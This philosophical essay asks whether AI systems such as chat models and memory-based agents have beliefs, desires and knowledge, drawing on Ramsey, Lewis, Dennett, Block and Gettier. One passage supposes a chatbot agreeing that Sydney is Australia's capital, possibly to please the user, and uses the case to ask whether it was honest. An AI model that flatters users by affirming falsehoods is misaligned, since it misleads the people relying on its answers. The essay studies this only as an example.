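An investigator has to show that a system has beliefs and also say what it believes. Frank Ramsey gives an early answer to the second problem in his half of *Facts and Propositions* (1927), a symposium with Moore. He observes that we might say a chicken believes a certain sort of caterpillar to be poisonous, and mean only that it avoids eating such caterpillars because of unpleasant experiences with them. He suggests that this behavior is a belief that the caterpillars are poisonous because it is useful if and only if they are. Avoiding them saves the chicken from illness if they are poisonous but makes it miss a meal if they are not. Ramsey then turns to beliefs that people express in words, and holds that their importance also lies in their causes and especially their effects.

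Later philosophers, notably J. T. Whyte, developed the remark about the chicken into a theory called success semantics. In this theory, the content of a belief is the condition that guarantees the success of the actions that the belief and the relevant desires would together cause. Ana's walk to platform 2 gets her onto her train if the train leaves from there, so she believes that the train leaves from platform 2.

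The word "guarantees" is a problem, because the train may break down or Ana may fall on the stairs. A condition that guaranteed her success would have to exclude every such obstacle, including many she has never thought of. *Success Semantics and Partial Belief* discusses a different problem. Ida believes p only to degree 0.5, and someone offers her a bet that pays $500 if p is false and costs nothing otherwise. She accepts, and her action succeeds if p is false, whereas the theory needs it to succeed if p is true. Defenders reply that the content depends on what the state would cause if it were a full belief, but the paper disputes this. The reply would also be hard to apply to a neural network, because an investigator would first have to know what an internal state would be like at full strength.

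The theory also presupposes that we know what the believer wants. Robert Stalnaker therefore defines belief and desire together, in a passage that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote. Someone who desires p is disposed to do things that would generally make p true if their beliefs were correct. Someone who believes p is disposed to do things that would generally get them what they want if p and their other beliefs were correct.

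These definitions resemble two equations with two unknowns, but more than one combination of beliefs and desires can fit the same behavior. Ana went to platform 2 after seeing the board. Suppose instead that she wants to miss her train, which is worth 10 to her, and that she believes departure boards are wrong 95% of the time. She then thinks it 95% likely that the train leaves from platform 1, so going to platform 2 has an expected utility of 9.5, the same as before. Both descriptions predict that she will go to whichever platform the board shows.

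Lewis accepted that principles connecting content with causes and effects fall far short of settling what someone believes and wants. He added what he called principles of humanity, which favor attributing attitudes that would be reasonable for someone who has lived the believer's life. These exclude the interpretation on which Ana wants to miss trains. It is less clear what they exclude for an AI system, which has not lived a life like hers. *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, a 2026 conference abstract, argues that several incompatible sets of attitudes may fit an AI agent equally well. If so, "thought logging", David Chalmers's proposal to translate a system's internal processes into a running record of its attitudes, may have no single correct result.

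Far-fetched alternative descriptions do little harm, because nobody would use them to predict anything. Cases where both descriptions are reasonable are more worrying. Suppose a user insists that Sydney is the capital of Australia and a chatbot agrees. Perhaps the chatbot now believes this and wants to be accurate, or perhaps it still believes the capital is Canberra and wants to please. Both descriptions fit the exchange, but they have different implications for whether the chatbot was honest. Asking it the same question on behalf of someone with no stated opinion might help decide between them.

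### Functionalism, interpretationism and dispositionalism

Interpretationism relies on many of the same principles but uses them differently. It holds that a system has the beliefs and desires that best make sense of its behavior as rational. Donald Davidson imagined an interpreter who starts from a speaker's utterances and works out their meaning and the speaker's beliefs at the same time. Daniel Dennett's version also applies to systems that don't speak. We work out what a system ought to believe and want, given its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly, which Dennett calls taking the intentional stance. In his view, the system really has those beliefs if this method yields many reliable predictions of its behavior and we could not feasibly do as well by treating it as a mechanism.

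Dispositionalists hold that to believe something is to have certain tendencies. Stalnaker and Ruth Barcan Marcus focus on tendencies to act. Schwitzgebel also includes tendencies to think and feel, and his version allows for borderline cases of belief.

Because Lewis also makes rationality part of the definition, many readers have taken him for an interpretationist. Elliott blames this on Lewis's 1974 paper "Radical Interpretation", which Lewis later called too behavioristic. Unlike an interpretationist, who looks for beliefs that make sense of what the whole system does, Lewis looks for beliefs that make sense of the behavior a particular inner state typically causes, so his account requires such a state.

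A change to the weather station example shows how the theories differ. Suppose the station's programs stop working, and a technician many miles away reads its sensors and works its controls by radio, doing exactly what the programs would have done. When ice forms on the lens, the heater still comes on.

| View | What matters | Does the station believe that there is ice on its lens? |
|---|---|---|
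| Dennett's interpretationism | Whether treating the station as rational predicts its behavior | Yes, if no other practical method predicts as well |
| Stalnaker's dispositionalism | How the station tends to act | Yes |
| Schwitzgebel's dispositionalism | How it tends to act, think and feel | Borderline at best, because it only acts |
| Lewis's functionalism | Whether a state inside it plays the belief role | No, because the state that plays the role is in the technician |

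Dennett and Stalnaker could avoid these verdicts by counting the technician as part of the system, or by requiring the tendencies to have their basis inside the station. Either way, they would have to consider where the behavior comes from, as Lewis does.

The theories can also disagree in the other direction. Lewis imagines an unusual man, Karl, whose behavior gives no reason to think he believes himself a fool. But Karl is in the state that typically amounts to this belief in humans, so Lewis says he has it. An interpreter who considered only Karl would say he does not.

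Interpretationism makes it fairly easy to attribute beliefs to language models. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, consider the view that models merely transmit what people have written, as printing presses do. They argue that this view is hard to reconcile with cases where a model uses a new name to refer to something new. An interpretationist could explain these cases by saying that the model has its own beliefs and intentions.

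DeVita, in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, objects that interpretationism attributes far too many mental states. A story in which a robot vacuum cleaner wants to survey an apartment and clean it can be coherent without being true. The remote-controlled station supports this objection. DeVita would also avoid all psychological words for AI systems, because these words refer to states of living minds and brains. Functionalists reject this view of what the words refer to, so they can accept the objection to interpretationism and still use the words. In Chalmers's terms, a system has a "quasi-belief" if its behavior can be interpreted as that of a believer, whether or not it really believes anything. All sides can agree that the station has quasi-beliefs.

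### A bare model, a chat assistant and an agent

The bare network fits these principles least well. Text in the prompt can serve as its evidence, and its predictions are often consistent with what follows from that text. But it will continue a flat-earth pamphlet as readily as an astronomy textbook, so its outputs are not the sincere assertions of any one speaker, and they change with the author the prompt suggests. It also does not obviously want anything, since it outputs only probabilities.

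A network can still contain states that represent the world. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models meet key conditions of the main philosophical theories of representation. They treat dispositions to act as a separate question, as the list requires. A state that represented Paris as the capital of France but did not guide any action would satisfy the principle about evidence but not the one about action.

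Fine-tuning gives a chat assistant a more consistent voice, so the assertion principle applies to it better. The assistant can draw conclusions from what a user tells it and withdraw a statement when the user points out a mistake. But if it withdraws true statements just as readily under pressure, it is not revising beliefs in response to evidence. It also loses what it learns in a conversation when the conversation ends, unless the product stores it. Nearly all it does is reply, which makes it hard to tell what it wants beyond replying well.

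An agent with a written memory is the most likely to satisfy all of these principles. It records its observations, keeps them from day to day and uses them to choose among actions. Whether it revises its beliefs depends on what the software does when a new entry contradicts an old one.

### Whether a sentence in a file is a belief

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini base their argument on agents of this kind. In the Smallville simulation, which ran on GPT-3.5, each agent has a file of sentences, called its memory stream, that stores its observations and its plans, which can change as events unfold. GPT-3.5 scores the entries for importance and adds general conclusions about the agent's values and relationships. Observations add entries to the file, those entries lead to further ones, and together with the agent's goals they produce its actions. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini claim that Lewis's definition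 applies almost directly because of this pattern.

They make a similar case using other theories. Jerry Fodor held that beliefs must be states that have meaning and causal powers and that largely conform to common-sense psychology. They argue that the entries meet all three conditions, and that the agents' language of thought is English. If so, "beliefs" would be a genuine plural in Lewis's sense, at least for what is in the file.

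Calling a file "beliefs" does not make its sentences beliefs, because the label has no effect on what the agent does. The English meaning of a sentence does not determine what the agent believes either. Suppose the program negated every entry before giving it to the model, so that "The café is open" became "The café is closed". The agent would stay away from the café whenever the file contained "The café is open", so the sentence's role would make it a belief that the café is closed.

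The memory stream also mixes beliefs with desires. According to Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, the best candidate for a belief that p is an entry that expresses p, and the best candidate for a desire for p is an entry of the form "You desire that p". By the first criterion, the second entry is also a belief that the agent desires p. In people, desiring something and believing that you desire it are different states, because people can be wrong about what they want. The entry about the Valentine's Day party is a desire because the program supplies it to the planning step as a goal. If the model used it only as a fact about the agent and planned something else, the entry would be at most a belief.

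An entry has no effect unless the model selects it. An unselected entry could still count as a belief, since people rarely think about most of what they believe, but the model would have to select it when it mattered. Contradictions are a more serious problem. If one entry records that a neighbor is at home and a later one records that he is at the café, both may remain in the file, and the agent has revised its belief only if the model relies on the later one. Much of what guides the agent is also missing from the file. For example, the file doesn't need to include the fact that a party requires guests, because the network learned that in training.

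The argument therefore succeeds for a particular sentence only if that sentence guides the agent's behavior. Someone could check by changing the time of the party in the file from five o'clock to six. If the agent then invites people for six, plans its afternoon around six and corrects a neighbor who says five, the sentence is playing much of the role of a belief about when the party starts. If the agent still turns up at five, some other state is guiding it. Even when the sentence does guide the agent, the realizer is better described as the sentence together with the software and network that use it.

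### Whether chat models have desires for their beliefs to serve

On all of these definitions, a system that wants nothing has no beliefs, like the weather station without goals. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, examines chat models with this in mind. He adopts Dennett's theory because it makes attributing beliefs to them easier. In a small experiment, he asked ChatGPT 3.5 about the novelist Honoré de Balzac. It replied that Balzac married in Berdychiv, in Ukraine, that he was not in Rome on his wedding day, and that his bride was in Berdychiv too. It also said that Sally, who wanted to visit the town where her favorite author married, should go to Berdychiv. Frankish argues that we could have predicted these answers only by crediting the model with the belief that Balzac married there. In another trial it answered "Paris", but he considers the pattern strong enough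 to attribute millions of such beliefs to the model.

Frankish finds the model's desires much harder to identify. People speak because they want to inform, warn or persuade someone, and he traces these desires to the needs of living, social creatures. Because a language model has no needs, he attributes to it only a desire to play what he calls the chat game, in which a player gives replies that are cooperative by human standards, meaning informative, truthful, relevant and clear. He compares the model to a chess computer, which we can predict by supposing that it wants to play chess. He concludes that chat models are "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt", where "conatively bankrupt" means that they want almost nothing.

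Frankish attributes a desire to the chess computer, which has no needs either, so a lack of needs cannot rule out desires altogether. His stronger reason for denying chat models further desires is that the single desire he attributes to them already predicts everything they do. Whether this reason applies depends on the system. Frankish credits people with more desires because their speech is part of a much larger pattern of behavior, and agents that book tickets and repair software have some of that pattern too.

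A single desire is enough for beliefs to serve, but it leaves the content of those beliefs uncertain. As Frankish acknowledges, we could describe the chat model as believing that Balzac married in Berdychiv, or as believing that the sentence "Balzac married in Berdychiv" is a good one to use in the game. He suspects that the two descriptions would predict equally well and differ only in wording. For success semantics the difference is substantial, because saying "Berdychiv" wins the game if it meets the standards for a good reply, and it could meet them even if every biographer were wrong about where he married.

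The case is different for an agent that buys Sally a train ticket to Berdychiv. If the agent wants her to see the town where Balzac married, the ticket satisfies that desire only if he really married there, even if saying so would be an acceptable reply. But if the agent wants only to satisfy whoever set it the task, a ticket to the town that person expects is enough.

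## How much the principles must say

If a definition of belief required only that evidence cause the state and that the state combine with a desire to produce action, a thermostat would have beliefs. Its metal strip bends when the room cools, and the bent strip and the setting on the dial together switch on the heating. The toy theory of the weather station excludes the thermostat because it also requires beliefs about which acts bring about which results, and nothing in a thermostat represents the fact that heating warms a room. Each principle we add excludes more systems, eventually including some that do have beliefs. If a believer had to satisfy all six kinds of principle, dogs and infants would fail because they assert nothing, and an unfamiliar mind might fail for reasons nobody has thought of.

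A definition is thin if it has few principles and rich if it has many. In *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978), Block called a theory liberal if it attributes mental states to things that lack them, and chauvinist if it denies mental states to things that have them. He argued that every version of functionalism makes one error or the other.

### The charge of liberalism

Block's simplest illustration is a machine that sells Coke for ten cents. In state 1, a dime releases a Coke and a nickel moves the machine to state 2. In state 2, a nickel releases a Coke, a dime releases a Coke and five cents change, and either coin returns the machine to state 1. Someone could call state 1 "wanting a dime" and state 2 "wanting a nickel". No functionalist would, but Block argues that functionalists make the same kind of claim about a much longer table of states, inputs and outputs.

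His best-known case uses a table long enough to describe a person. For every combination of state and sensory signal, it lists what you would do and what state you would go into next. Block imagines that the government of China persuades a billion citizens to carry out the table for an hour. Satellites display the current state, and each citizen handles one entry. When the state and signal in that entry occur together, the citizen radios a response to an artificial body and changes the display. The whole system is functionally equivalent to you. Block doubts that it has a mind, and especially that it feels anything.

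*Four Challenges to Functionalism* (2007) attributes the doubt to the system's size. A microbe-sized philosopher traveling through a human brain would see widely spaced objects exchanging signals for no apparent reason, and might also conclude that nothing there could think. *A Closer Look at the Chinese Nation Argument* (Sayan, 1987) reports Paul and Patricia Churchland's objection that the simulation would need at least 10 to the power of 30 million people. Block's argument requires only that the system be possible in principle, so their objection mainly weakens our confidence that we can imagine it.

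Hilary Putnam had proposed ruling out such cases by stipulating that a creature that feels pain cannot consist of parts that could feel pain themselves. Block answers with a story about tiny people who fly spaceships that behave exactly like our elementary particles. If you lived among matter made of these ships, your body would gradually come to consist of them, but you would presumably go on thinking as before.

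Block recognizes that his nation of China thought experiment is a weaker objection to functionalism about belief than to functionalism about experience. We can apparently imagine two functionally identical people, one of whom sees red where the other sees green. It is much harder to imagine two functionally identical people who differ only in that one believes p and disbelieves q while the other does the reverse, because some possible situation would surely lead them to act differently.

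Another of Block's arguments bears on language models, which are trained on human text. The imaginary system is designed to mimic a person, so its design can explain its screams and winces even if it is not in pain. Block concludes that if our only reason to think something has a mind is that it was built to match us, differences between its inner workings and ours are reasons for doubt. By the same reasoning, a model's humanlike remarks are weak evidence of belief when imitation would explain them equally well. The argument is weaker if investigators also find internal states with the right causes and effects.

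### The charge of chauvinism

Psychofunctionalists, who take the role from scientific psychology, can avoid liberalism by requiring a believer to process information as people do. Block objects that this excludes too much. He imagines Martians who trade with us, enjoy our films and write for our journals, but who process information differently. For example, they might store many facts and infer little, while we store a few and infer the rest. Denying that they have any beliefs would be chauvinist. A definition based on common sense can include them, since it does not mention these details.

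The same difficulty arises with inputs and outputs. If we describe them only as "input 1" or "output 7", Block argues, a wealthy enthusiast could manipulate the economy of Bolivia until its credits and debits had the same formal pattern as a person's perceptions and actions. If we describe outputs as movements of arms and legs, we exclude intelligent creatures shaped like snakes. Block doubts that any physical description is specific enough to exclude Bolivia's economy and general enough to include every possible mind.

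*Four Challenges to Functionalism* rules out the Bolivia case by requiring that a system be suitably connected to the surroundings its beliefs are about. On this approach, a belief that there is a chair in the room must help the system deal with chairs, using whatever limbs or instruments it has. A chatbot is connected to chairs mostly through text, so a definition that required perception and movement would exclude it, while one that accepted reading and replying might not. Common sense developed among creatures that both talk and move about, so it gives little guidance on how much of this connection a believer needs.

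Block hoped that a universal psychology might one day cover unfamiliar creatures, perhaps with a family of "belieflike" concepts. He saw no way to tell whether such a science is possible, and thought that even if it were, it would yield no definite answer about many possible creatures.

### The lookup-table machine

A definition can also be too thin because it leaves out how a system's states affect one another. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block suggests that programmers could fill the table for his conversation machine by listing every conversation that two people could type in an hour and keeping those in which one party's replies are sensible. They might choose the replies that his Aunt Bertha would give. When a user types sentence A, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its next sentence, B. When the user types C, it searches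 for conversations that begin with A, B and C, and so on. The machine can respond sensibly to anything, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster" and that any wit it shows belongs to the programmers.

Nobody could build the machine in practice. Block roughly estimates that there are 10<sup>15</sup> meaningful twenty-word sentences, so there are 10<sup>1500</sup> possible hour-long conversations of a hundred sentences, more than the number of particles in the universe. But Block is attacking the idea that intelligence is just the capacity to reply sensibly, and a machine that is possible only in principle can be a counterexample to that. He also does not think it is chauvinist to deny that the machine is intelligent, because we can say that one kind of process never amounts to thinking without saying that all thinkers must use the same process. *Behaviorism and psychologism* defends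 behaviorism by arguing that the machine's linguistic behavior shows its lack of intelligence, so we do not need to consider its inner process.

*Four Challenges to Functionalism* explains why nothing in the table has the causes and effects of a belief. The user's typing determines which entry the machine consults, but every entry existed before the conversation began, and no entry produces another. Beliefs develop from earlier beliefs. A state counts as the belief that if p then q partly because it tends, together with the belief that p, to cause the belief that q. This is already a platitude, so the common-sense definition excludes the machine without needing an extra clause.

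The difference shows when we change one item. If Ana comes to believe that the museum shuts on Tuesdays instead of Mondays, she will plan different visits, give different advice and draw different conclusions. But changing one reply in the table from "Monday" to "Tuesday" leaves the machine's other replies the same. A definition that requires a single state to have many effects therefore excludes the lookup table, and it need not mention neurons or any other material.

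### Newman's objection

Even a definition with many principles may be weaker than it seems, because a Ramsey sentence is true as long as something fits the principles. In 1927, Bertrand Russell argued that we know only the structure of the physical world beyond our perceptions, meaning the pattern of relations among things but not what the relations are. The mathematician Max Newman replied in 1928 that, if so, we know almost nothing about that world except how many things it contains.

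Suppose a theory describes a machine with exactly four internal states: noticing, believing, intending and checking. Each state prompts the next, and checking prompts noticing again. If we replace both the names of the states and the word "prompts" with variables, the resulting Ramsey sentence is true as long as the machine has exactly four states and some relation links them in a loop. In set theory, any collection of ordered pairs counts as a relation. If we number the states, the collection (1, 2), (2, 3), (3, 4), (4, 1) is a loop, and it exists whatever the machine does. The Ramsey sentence is therefore true of every machine with exactly four states.

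Demopoulos and Friedman, in *The Concept of Structure in The Analysis of Matter*, quote a letter in which Russell conceded that Newman had shown his claim to be "either false or trivial". Their work in the 1980s revived the objection and applied it to theories that keep their observational terms. Imagine another machine with four internal states, which has a rain sensor and a movable roof:

| State | Sensor | Roof |
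|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wet | Shut |
| 2 | Wet | Shut |
| 3 | Dry | Shut |
| 4 | Dry | Open |

A theory has two principles: the machine believes that it is raining whenever the sensor is wet, and the roof is shut whenever the machine believes this. Its Ramsey sentence is the claim that some collection of states includes every state with a wet sensor and no state with an open roof. Two of the sixteen possible collections fit. One contains states 1 and 2, and the other contains states 1, 2 and 3. Such a collection exists unless the sensor is wet in some state while the roof is open. The Ramsey sentence therefore amounts only to the claim that the roof is shut whenever the sensor is wet, which we could observe without mentioning belief.

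Lewis's requirement that exactly one thing fit does not solve the problem. Here two collections fit, the states with a wet sensor and the states with a shut roof. If the roof were open in state 3, only the collection of states 1 and 2 would fit, and the belief that it is raining would just be the sensor's being wet.

Demopoulos and Friedman argue that, in general, if a theory is consistent and its observable consequences are true, its Ramsey sentence must also be true, provided the right number of things exist. *Does the Truth of a Ramsey Sentence Reduce to its Observational Consequences?* (2013) corrects this slightly by adding that there must also be a way to fill in the unobserved part of the theory without changing any observable facts. The correction makes no difference for a machine with four states.

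*Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!* distinguishes two readings of Russell. On the first, we know only that some relations or other fit the theory, which tells us only how many things there are. On the second, we know the structure of the particular relations that hold among things, which tells us a great deal even if we don't know which things they are. The problem for a theory of belief is to say what makes a relation matter.

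### Causal roles and natural properties

One reply is to keep the word "causes" in the Ramsey sentence instead of replacing it with a variable. Lewis stated the roles of mental states in causal terms from the start, and a collection of pairs causes nothing. In the loop theory, let "prompts" mean "causes the machine to go next into". If a machine has four states and each state has one fixed successor, it can work in 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 ways. Only six of these form a loop through all four states, so the Ramsey sentence is now false of the other 250.

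The causal reading still does not identify which state is believing, because every state has the same place in the loop. Adding that light causes noticing would settle this, since believing would then be the state that comes after the one light causes. The causal reading also improves the theory of the roof. The wet sensor must cause the machine's belief, and the belief must cause the roof to shut. Neither the sensor's being wet nor the roof's being shut can be the belief, because nothing causes itself.

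In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, Chalmers (2012) similarly uses causation to say when a physical system carries out a computation. Each state of the system must reliably cause the right next state, including in cases that never arise. A system doesn't qualify just because it happened to pass through states that we can match to the steps of a program. He considers a computation with 1,000 components, each with ten possible values. A system that carries it out must behave correctly in all 10<sup>1000</sup> combinations, which hardly any system does by accident.

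The causal reply is less effective for a neural network, whose activity halfway through a calculation is a long list of numbers. Some lists would lead the network to answer "yes" when someone asks whether it is raining. Whenever evidence of rain leads the network to say yes, the evidence first produces one of these lists, which then causes the answer. The set of all such lists therefore always has the required cause and effect, so claiming that such a set exists adds nothing to the claim that the network gives those answers. Chalmers's definition permits such sets because it lets one state of a program correspond to many physical states.

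A stricter definition could require that the belief have many effects in combination with different desires, and that we can change it without changing the desires. Chalmers similarly requires a computation's components to correspond to separate parts of the system. He suggests distinct physical regions but allows alternatives, which matters because a network may spread one piece of information over many units.

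The other reply is to require the collection to be a natural property, meaning that its members really resemble one another and aren't just listed together. Newman anticipated a version of this reply. He took four things, named one with a Latin letter and three with Greek letters, and considered the relation of having names from different alphabets. This relation links the thing with the Latin name to each of the other three. It is more than an arbitrary list of pairs, but we learn nothing interesting about the four things from it. Carnap later proposed treating the naturalness of relations as a basic concept of logic, which Demopoulos and Friedman consider absurd. Raatikainen objects that "natural" is itself a theoretical term, so a complete theory would have to replace it with a variable too.

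That objection is strongest against someone who wants to replace every theoretical term at once. A definition of belief has to replace only mental terms, and can take "cause" and "natural" from the rest of science. For a network, a reasonable test of naturalness is whether a simple rule, chosen using some cases, also picks out the right activity patterns in new ones. The rule might be, for example, that a weighted sum of certain numbers exceeds a fixed value. A list fails this test because it doesn't cover new cases. But it isn't obvious when a rule stops being simple, and a complicated enough rule can reproduce any list.

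### Thirteen answers and one hidden number

The same problem arises when investigators infer a belief from behavior. Suppose they ask a model thirteen yes-or-no questions about what to do on a frozen lake and try to explain its answers by a single hidden number between 0 and 1, its degree of belief that the ice is safe. There are 2<sup>13</sup> = 8,192 possible patterns of answers. If the investigators may decode the number in any way they like, they can divide the range from 0 to 1 into 8,192 intervals and assign one pattern to each. Some number will then fit any answers the model gives, even yes to driving on the ice and no to walking on it.

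Suppose that each answer is yes if the number exceeds a fixed threshold for that question, such as 0.6 for walking and 0.95 for driving, and no otherwise. As the number rises from 0 to 1, the answers change from no to yes one at a time, or several at once if they share a threshold. There can be anywhere from 0 to 13 yes answers, and the thresholds determine which questions get them, so at most 14 patterns remain. The chance that a random pattern is one of them is at most 14 in 8,192, or about 1 in 585.

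The investigators must not choose the thresholds to suit a single set of answers, because they could fit any such set by giving low thresholds to the questions the model answered yes and high thresholds to the rest. They need several sets of answers, collected after giving the model different evidence about the ice. If it answers that it would walk but not skate on one occasion, and the reverse on another, no fixed thresholds fit both.

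Smolin and Wilder, whose experiment inferred hidden beliefs from models' decisions, point out that one real number can encode arbitrary behavior if the rules for decoding it are flexible enough. They therefore restrict the rules so that the belief affects decisions through preferences that people can understand. They also require the belief to contain all the information about the outcome that the model uses in its decisions. These restrictions make it possible for evidence to refute the attribution of a belief.

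### Ten platitudes, of which six must hold

Lewis's tolerance for mistakes in common sense, which lets a realizer satisfy most of the platitudes and not all, also makes the definition thinner. Suppose there are ten, and at least six must hold. The number of ways to qualify is

C(10,6) + C(10,7) + C(10,8) + C(10,9) + C(10,10) = 210 + 120 + 45 + 10 + 1 = 386

where C(10,6) is the number of ways to choose six things from ten. There are 1,024 combinations of platitudes that a system could satisfy, so more than a third of them are enough.

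Believers of this kind can have little in common. If one satisfies platitudes 1 to 6 and another satisfies 5 to 10, they share only 5 and 6. A third believer might satisfy 1 to 4, 7 and 8, and then no platitude is true of all three. We could predict very little about a new system from the fact that it believes something.

With a threshold of eight, there are only 56 ways to qualify, and any two believers share at least six platitudes. But if three of the ten concern speech, animals can satisfy seven at most, so none of them counts as having beliefs. The higher threshold makes the definition less liberal but also makes it chauvinist. Block notes that requiring only most of the platitudes creates another problem, because two different mental states may satisfy most of the same ones. A guess and a belief, for example, can both guide action and lead to inferences, and may differ mainly in how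 long they last.

### Where to set the standard

A fixed threshold gives everyone the same public rule to apply to a person, a dog or a chatbot, and nobody can adjust it after seeing the results. It also allows for unusual believers and for errors in the platitudes. Its main weakness is that the count depends on how we divide the platitudes. If we split "people tend to believe what their senses show them" into separate principles for sight, hearing and touch, a system that responds well to its senses gains two points without changing.

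Weights could correct for this. Suppose responding to evidence and guiding action count for 3 each, inference and revision for 2 each, and assertion and stability for 1 each, with a pass mark of 8. A dog that satisfies the principles about evidence, action, revision and stability scores 9 and passes. A chatbot that satisfies those about evidence, inference, assertion and stability scores 7 and fails, but it would pass if assertion counted for 2. Guiding action plausibly matters more than assertion, since animals that can't speak have beliefs, but we can't tell from common sense how much more.

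We could instead make a few principles indispensable. If two particular principles of the ten must hold, and at least six in all, the number of ways to qualify falls from 386 to 163. Two believers may still share only two principles, but these are now the same two for everyone, so we always know at least that much about anything we call a believer. However, an indispensable principle can be too strict. Lewis considered the possibility that nobody could ever believe they were in pain without being in pain, and that this principle was too important to be wrong. He neither accepted nor rejected the idea, but he recognized that, if it were true, someone whose inner states broke the principle even once would have no mental states at all. An indispensable principle should therefore describe a tendency, which allows occasional exceptions.

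Some systems may be more like believers than others, without any sharp boundary. This view avoids an arbitrary cutoff and suits borderline creatures, perhaps including insects, about which people have no firm opinion. Likeness to a believer is different from confidence, since a system could be only slightly like a believer and still be in a state that resembles certainty. But a single score for likeness doesn't show which features of belief a system lacks. A system that stores facts but never acts on them could score the same as one that acts on information it immediately forgets. A score of 60% would also be of little use to someone who wants to know whether a chatbot lied.

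The standard might also depend on why we are asking. To predict whether an agent will act on what it has read, we mainly need to know whether the information lasts long enough to guide its choices. To judge whether a chatbot lied, we need to know its state when it made the statement, however briefly that state lasted. A researcher who says which principles matter for the purpose, and tests those, gives readers more useful information than an overall verdict would. But if purpose alone sets the standard, two people can disagree about whether the same system believes something and both be right. A developer could choose a rich definition to deny that a model had deceived anyone, then a thin one to advertise how much the model knows.

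This problem is smaller if an investigator's purpose can only add requirements to a fixed core. The best candidates for the core are responding to evidence and combining with desires to guide action, because a state that tends to do neither does not do what beliefs are for. The core should also require a single state to do both across many situations, which excludes the lookup table. An investigator could then add stability for one purpose and sincere assertion for another, but would have to state any such addition.

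## Whether knowledge can be defined by its role

Suppose developers finish training a language model in March, when every web page about a small town names Ortega as its mayor. In July a user asks the model who the mayor is, and it answers "Ortega". If nothing has changed in the town since March, most people would say the model knows this. If Ortega lost an election in June, the model does not know who the mayor is, because nobody can know something false. If Ortega won the June election by a single vote, the answer is true, but the model would have given the same answer if Ortega had lost, so it seems to be right by luck.

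The network and its dispositions are identical in all three cases, so if belief depends only on what a state does in the system, the model has the same belief each time. But what it knows also depends on what happened in the town.

Lewis's method can allow for this, because the terms that a theory takes for granted may describe anything the audience already understands, including towns and elections. Let x be the state that plays the belief role, as in the toy theory of the weather station. A simple definition of knowledge, K, is then

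K(p) if and only if x(p) & p & R(p)

Here x(p) means that the system believes p, p by itself means that p is true, and R(p) means that a reliable process produced the belief. The right-hand side does not contain the word "know", so the definition is not circular. Philosophers call a role long-armed if it extends beyond the system to the things its states are about.

Defining knowledge by a long-armed role raises problems. An engineer who read every number in the network might find out what the model believes, but could not find out what it knows without also checking who the mayor is. The model can stop knowing who the mayor is without changing in any way. Knowledge also seems to have no effects of its own, since an agent built on the model would address the same letter to Ortega in all three cases. The cases differ only later, in whether the letter reaches the mayor. Functionalists must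 therefore either include such distant effects in the role or say that the only mental part of knowledge is the belief.

### Five principles about knowledge

Common sense includes at least five principles about knowledge.

| Principle | Example of a belief that fails it |
|---|---|
| Truth: what someone knows is true | The model still names Ortega after Ortega has lost |
| Reliable origin: knowledge comes from a source or method that is usually right | The model learned the name from a parody site that happened to have it right |
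| No luck: someone who knows is not right by accident | Ortega kept the job by one vote after training ended |
| Action and assertion: people may act on what they know, and say it | The model leans only slightly toward "Ortega", too little to justify sending a legal notice |
| Informants: someone who knows is a good person to ask | The model is right about Ortega but confidently wrong about most other towns |

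A belief must be true to count as knowledge. If it needed to satisfy only most of these principles, a well-supported false belief could qualify, since it may come from a reliable source, be reasonable to act on and belong to someone worth asking. The other four principles can hold to different degrees, and philosophers disagree about which of them matter most.

### Reliability and luck

Ramsey himself gave a definition much like the simple one above. In *Knowledge*, a note from 1929, he argues that a belief is knowledge if it is true, certain (fully believed) and obtained by a reliable process. In *Ramsey’s Reliabilism*, Tang (2025) notes that Ramsey called this view "a kind of pragmatism", and argues that he was open to revising the concept of knowledge as well as describing it. David Armstrong and Alvin Goldman defended similar accounts decades later.

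A Ramsey sentence can include all three conditions, but someone has to specify the process. Suppose the model names the right mayor for 97% of towns in March but only 80% in July, because some towns have voted in between. Recalling a mayor's name from training is then reliable by the March figure but doubtful by the July figure. If we narrow the process to recalling the mayor of a town that has not voted since March, the July figure may be close to 97% again. An investigator who chose the description after seeing the answer could make almost any true belief count as knowledge.

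Reliability also does not rule out luck. In 1963 Edmund Gettier published an article with examples of justified true beliefs that are not knowledge. In a later example, John sees what looks like a sheep in a field and concludes that there is a sheep there. He is looking at a dog, but his belief is true because a real sheep is standing in the field, out of sight. Similarly, a chatbot with a search tool could be asked who the mayor of Newport is, find a page about a different Newport, and answer "Ortega", which happens to be the name of both mayors. Its answer is true and comes from a method that usually works, but the chatbot does not know who the mayor is.

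*Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (2026) describes what it calls an architectural form of Gettier's problem. Common agent frameworks blur the difference between observing something and generating text about it, so a claim can be treated as knowledge without any connection to the fact that would make it true. For example, an agent might call a "lookup" tool that is really another language model making a guess, and then record the guess as an observation. The comparison with Gettier is loose. The agent's mistake is more like taking a rumor for an eyewitness report, because the guess has little support and may well be false, whereas John's belief is true and he has good reason for it.

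A Ramsey sentence could exclude luck by adding a condition about what would have happened in other circumstances. Robert Nozick proposed that someone who knows p would not believe it if it were false. The model fails this condition if Ortega might have resigned in May, because it would still have output "Ortega". On Nozick's proposal, a model without access to current information would know very few facts that can change. A weaker condition is that the belief could not easily have been false, given how the system formed it. This allows the model to know who the mayor is in a town where resignations are rare and no election was due. But "easily" is vague, and the definition is circular after all if we can decide what could easily have happened only by asking whether we would call the belief knowledge.

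The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gettier Problems* reports that almost all philosophers accepted Gettier's refutation of the traditional definition of knowledge, but that no replacement has won a consensus. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* adds that the "traditional" definition may never have been widely accepted. The lack of an agreed definition is less of a problem for Lewis's method than for a conventional analysis, because the method can use a list of principles that nobody has managed to condense into a formula. The list can even include the judgment that John does not know there is a sheep in the field.

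### Knowledge as a mental state in its own right

Timothy Williamson gave up the search for a formula for knowledge. He holds that knowing is a mental state in its own right, not a compound of belief and other ingredients. He describes it as the most general attitude that people can have only toward truths. For example, seeing that it is raining and remembering that it rained are both ways of knowing.

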